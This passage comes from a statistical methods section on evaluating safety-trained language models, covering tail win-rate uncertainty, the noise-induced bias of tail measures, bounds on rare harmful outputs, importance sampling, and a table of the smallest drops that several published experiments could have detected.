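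[variance within the tail + (1 − α) × (cut-off − CVaR)²] / (α × n)

Suppose win-rates on the worst eighth of prompts (the tail) are spread evenly from 0% to 40%. Their average is 20% and their variance is 133. With 100 prompts, the standard error of that average is √((133 + 0.875 × 400) / 12.5) = 6.2 points, almost twice the 3.3 points you would get by treating the tail as a fixed set of prompts. Ruling out a three-point drop in this average would take about 5,300 prompts if the two models' errors were independent, or 2,700 if their correlation were 0.5.

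Tail measures are also biased downwards, because the prompts with the lowest measured win-rates include some on which the model was just unlucky. If a model's true win-rate were 60% on every prompt and the measurements had a random error of 10 points, the worst eighth of prompts would average about 44%, compared with 52% if the error were five points. A model that gives more consistent answers can therefore score better on tail measures without being better on difficult prompts. This could account for some of the improvement in the cross-play experiment, since the tail-sensitive models gave the most consistent responses. The bias is smaller when prompts differ a lot in difficulty. Researchers can remove most of the bias by using half of the responses to identify the worst prompts and the other half to measure the win-rate on them.

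### Rare harmful outputs

If a model produces no harmful output in *n* independent responses, the 95% upper limit on its true rate of harmful outputs is about 3/n. After 400 such responses, the rate could still be 0.75%.

Four responses to each of 100 prompts also give 400 responses, but they are not independent. If all four responses to a prompt were always equally safe, the sample would contain only 100 independent observations and the limit would be 3%. Showing that the rate is below one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 independent responses.

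Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, reduce this number with importance sampling. They draw responses from a second model that produces harmful outputs more often, then correct for the difference. For a given prompt, the estimated rate is

the average of [1 if the response is harmful, otherwise 0] × (its probability under the tested model / its probability under the second model)

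Suppose the tested model produces a harmful response once in 10,000 responses and the second model does so 20% of the time. In 500 samples from the second model, about 100 will be harmful. If each of those is 2,000 times less likely under the tested model, the estimated rate of harmful responses for the tested model is 100 × 0.0005 / 500, or one in 10,000. A direct sample of 500 from the tested model would contain no harmful responses 95% of the time.

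The estimate is right on average if the second model can produce every response that the tested model can. Its precision depends on the probability ratios, since a few responses with very large ratios can dominate the average. Angell and colleagues used 10 to 20 times fewer responses than direct sampling and got matching estimates.

The method estimates a rate for one prompt at a time, so a study still needs enough prompts to represent ordinary use. The judge's mistakes also affect the estimate. If the true rate is one in 10,000 but the judge wrongly labels one safe response in 1,000 as harmful, the estimate will be about 11 in 10,000.

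### What the main experiments could have detected

The final table lists estimates of the smallest drop each experiment had an 80% chance of detecting with a two-sided test at the 5% level. Except in the RAD row, the estimates cover only noise from the choice of prompts, so the smallest detectable drop for a training method would be larger. None of the experiments could reliably have detected a three-point drop. Several found differences much larger than their smallest detectable drop, so the table gives no reason to doubt those results.

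RAD has only three runs, so it can reliably detect only differences of about 3.3 between-run standard deviations or more. OpenAI's human comparison of safe-completion and refusal training used 2,000 prompts, enough to detect a difference of about three points. It is not in the table because both models had safety training.

| Experiment | Prompts | Training runs | Uncertainty reported | Smallest detectable drop | Assumed values |
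|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-play, average win-rate on one stratum | 100 (136 for mild harms) | Number not stated | Bootstrap 95% intervals for combined win-rate | 7 points (6 for mild harms) | Standard deviation of 25 points |
| Cross-play, worst eighth of one stratum | About 12 of 100 | Number not stated | Margins for each model | 17 points | Tail as in the example above, correlation of 0.5 |
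| RAD against Safe RLHF, reward win-rate | BeaverTails test set | 3 | Standard deviations across runs for the safety results | 10 points | Standard deviation of 3 points across runs |
| HC-RLHF against Safe RLHF, helpfulness | 100 | 1 (assumed) | None | 13 points | Ties as common as in the published result |
| BFPO against Zephyr, AlpacaEval 2.0 | 800 (assumed) | 1 (assumed) | None for the main results | 5 points | Scores near 12%, no correlation between models |
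| SafeDPO against helpfulness-only DPO, GPT-5.1 as judge | About 800 | 1 (assumed) | Standard errors across three runs for reward scores | 5 points | Single verdicts, standard deviation of 50 points |
| SafeDPO against SFT, human ratings | 100 | 1 (assumed) | None | 14 points | Standard deviation of 50 points |
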